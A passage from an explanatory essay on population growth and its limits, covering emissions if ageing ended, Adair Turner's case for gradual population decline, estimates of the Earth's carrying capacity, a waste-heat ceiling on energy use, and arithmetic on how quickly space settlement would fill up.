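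As a rough estimate, an increase of 47 per cent over 80 years adds about half a percentage point a year to *g*. This raises future emissions in the formula from 50 to about 66 times the present yearly amount, and total emissions by about 16 per cent. Budolfson and colleagues expect warming to peak at 2.5 to 3°C in their simple example, so longer lives would add a little under half a degree.

According to passages quoted by Fight Aging!, Hughes and colleagues also projected that income per person would be 30 per cent above the base case in 2100, since healthy people could work for much longer. With 47 per cent more people, the world economy would be about 1.9 times as large as in the base case. The average retirement age would have to reach 114 by 2100, and spending on public pensions would still rise from 6 to about 14 per cent of GDP.

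An economy that large would use a great deal of energy. Atmospheric carbon dioxide would pass 600 parts per million, more than twice the pre-industrial level, even with quite optimistic assumptions about efficiency and renewable power. Burning more coal could raise it to 800 or above. Reducing the share of people who are undernourished might be nearly impossible without food technologies that are not yet in sight.

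Fight Aging! objects that the model lets technology improve only through longer working lives and higher GDP, although people also develop new technology in response to shortages. It argues that the same model, run in the 1930s, would have predicted far worse food problems because it could not have included the high-yield crops developed later.

The objection is strong for a world transformed by AI, because a scenario in which science ends ageing within 20 years but improves farming and power stations at the old pace is not very consistent. It is weaker as a general reassurance. Inventing a clean power station does not close the old ones, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The scenario mostly shows that ending ageing would make clean energy more urgent.

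### The case for gradual decline

Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, thinks a slow fall in population would make people better off. In *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025), he suggests that the best fertility rate for human welfare may lie between 1.6 and 1.9 children per woman.

People usually worry that low fertility will leave too few workers to support the old. Turner argues that raising retirement ages in line with life expectancy removes about half of the expected burden in Britain. Children need support too, so more births would increase the burden for 20 years before reducing it. Budolfson and colleagues find the same pattern and credit earlier work led by Marois, among others.

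Productivity growth has also more than offset ageing so far. In rich countries, the share of adult life that people spend at work has fallen by at least 60 per cent since 1800, while GDP per person has risen fifteenfold. Turner expects robots and AI to continue these trends, and considers it absurd to fear mass unemployment and a shortage of workers at the same time.

Turner's positive argument concerns things that technology can't make more of. As other goods become cheaper, people spend more of their income competing for homes in the best places. He cites research in which migration equal to 1 per cent of an American county's population was associated with 3.8 per cent higher house prices, and growth in the native-born population had about twice that effect. Wild places, clean rivers and empty beaches are also easier to share among fewer people.

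Land for clean power is another example. Solar panels on 1 per cent of the world's land could generate twice the electricity the world now uses. But Bangladesh, with 1,300 people per square kilometre, would need 6 to 10 per cent of its land to match Europe's electricity use per person.

Turner also expects a smaller workforce to limit the inequality that AI may cause, just as wages rose after the Black Death killed much of Europe's population. A smaller workforce would have this effect only while there are jobs that machines can't do as cheaply as people. If robots could do everything, the number of human workers would hardly affect wages.

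On innovation, Turner points out that a few thousand scientists went from knowing almost nothing about the atomic nucleus to producing nuclear power in about 50 years. Jones would reply that each advance now takes more researchers than the last. This objection would matter less if AI did much of the research, as Turner also expects.

Kuruc replies that rules matter more for the environment than population size does. Tiny bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, while some much larger societies have cleaned up their air and water. He accepts that limits on fishing, for instance, are easier to bear when fewer people share the catch.

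The hardest problem for Turner is how the decline would end. He estimates that a lasting TFR of 1.75 would shrink the world's population by about 30 per cent in a century. The long-run formula gives about 45 per cent, although momentum would make the first century's fall smaller. At the formula's rate, 10 billion people would become 1.6 billion after 300 years. The benefits Turner describes come from a smaller population, but stopping the decline would eventually require fertility to return to replacement level, and no country has yet shown how to do that.

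### How many people the planet can support

Carrying capacity is the number of people an environment can support at a given level of technology and standard of living. In 1679 the Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek made one of the first estimates for the whole Earth. He estimated that its inhabited land was 13,385 times as large as Holland, which had about a million people, so it could hold about 13.4 billion if it were as crowded as Holland.

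The biologist Joel Cohen collected dozens of estimates of how many people the Earth can support in his 1995 book *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* They ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion, though most fell between 4 and 16 billion. The estimates did not converge as science advanced, because the answer depends on what people eat, how much energy they use, how equally they share, how much nature they want to keep and how long the population has to be sustained.

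Diet alone can change the number of people the world's grain could feed by a factor of four. The world harvests roughly 3 billion tonnes of grain a year. At 200 kilograms per person, enough for a mostly vegetarian diet, that would feed 15 billion people. At 800 kilograms, most of it fed to livestock, it would feed fewer than 4 billion.

Technology also changes how many people the planet can sustain. Eden and Kuruc mention a claim by ecologists that people are using the resources of 1.7 Earths. Taken literally, this means the planet could sustain only about 4.8 billion people living as people do now. But more than half of the 1.7 Earths is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. With clean energy, the same population would need less than one Earth.

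Estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity depend on assumptions about how people live, and AI could change nearly all of those assumptions. Cheap clean energy would allow desalination, indoor farming and recycling on a huge scale, which could raise the estimates. The same abundance could also let everyone live like today's rich, which would lower them again.

### The limit set by heat

Technology can't remove every limit to growth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The table shows this heat per unit of the Earth's surface area, assuming a population of 9 billion that grows by 0.5 per cent a year and energy use of 9 kilowatts per person, about the American average.

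| Years from now | Population | Waste heat, watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 billion | 0.16 |
| 200 | 24 billion | 0.4 |
| 400 | 66 billion | 1.2 |
| 650 | 230 billion | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 trillion | 23 |

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts per square metre, which eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. Waste heat alone would add as much heat after 650 years, and nearly six times as much after 1,000. By then the land would hold almost 9,000 people per square kilometre, about seven times Bangladesh's current density.

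Solar power would delay the problem, because the ground and the sea would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. But the sunlight reaching the surface averages only about 185 watts per square metre. Panels that turned a quarter of it into electricity would have to cover half the planet, oceans included, to supply 1.3 trillion people.

Halving each person's energy use to 4.5 kilowatts would not help for long either, because it would delay every row of the table by only about 140 years, the time the population takes to double. The limit applies to total energy use, so the world could reach it without population growth. If the population stayed at 9 billion and each person's energy use grew by 1 per cent a year from 9 kilowatts, waste heat would reach 4 watts per square metre in about 325 years.

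A faster-growing population would reach the limit much sooner. A group of 10 million people that grew by 2 per cent a year, as Hanson expects of some religious communities, would pass 230 billion in about 500 years. Its growth would have to stop well before then, through fewer births, more deaths or emigration from Earth.

### Why settling space only delays the limit

Moving people or their factories into space would relieve the Earth, but a steadily growing population would eventually outgrow any region that settlers could reach. Because nothing travels faster than light, settlers can reach at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years after *t* years. Its volume is 4/3 × π × *t*³, so doubling the time multiplies the most space they could have by eight. Steady growth multiplies the population by the same factor in every equal period.

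After *t* years, the volume of the sphere is growing by 3/*t* a year. That is faster than 0.5 per cent a year for the first 600 years and slower after that. Growth falls to 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years.

There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun. If settlers spread at the speed of light and every star could support 10 billion people, a population growing by 0.5 per cent a year would fill all the stars within reach in about 4,200 years. The population would then still be doubling about every 140 years, while the volume settlers could reach would take another 1,100 years to double.

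Settlers could support far more people by building habitats that captured all of a star's light. If every star were as bright as the Sun, each could supply about 40 billion trillion people with 9 kilowatts. A population growing by 0.5 per cent a year would use up even that in about 10,600 years, roughly as long as people have been farming.
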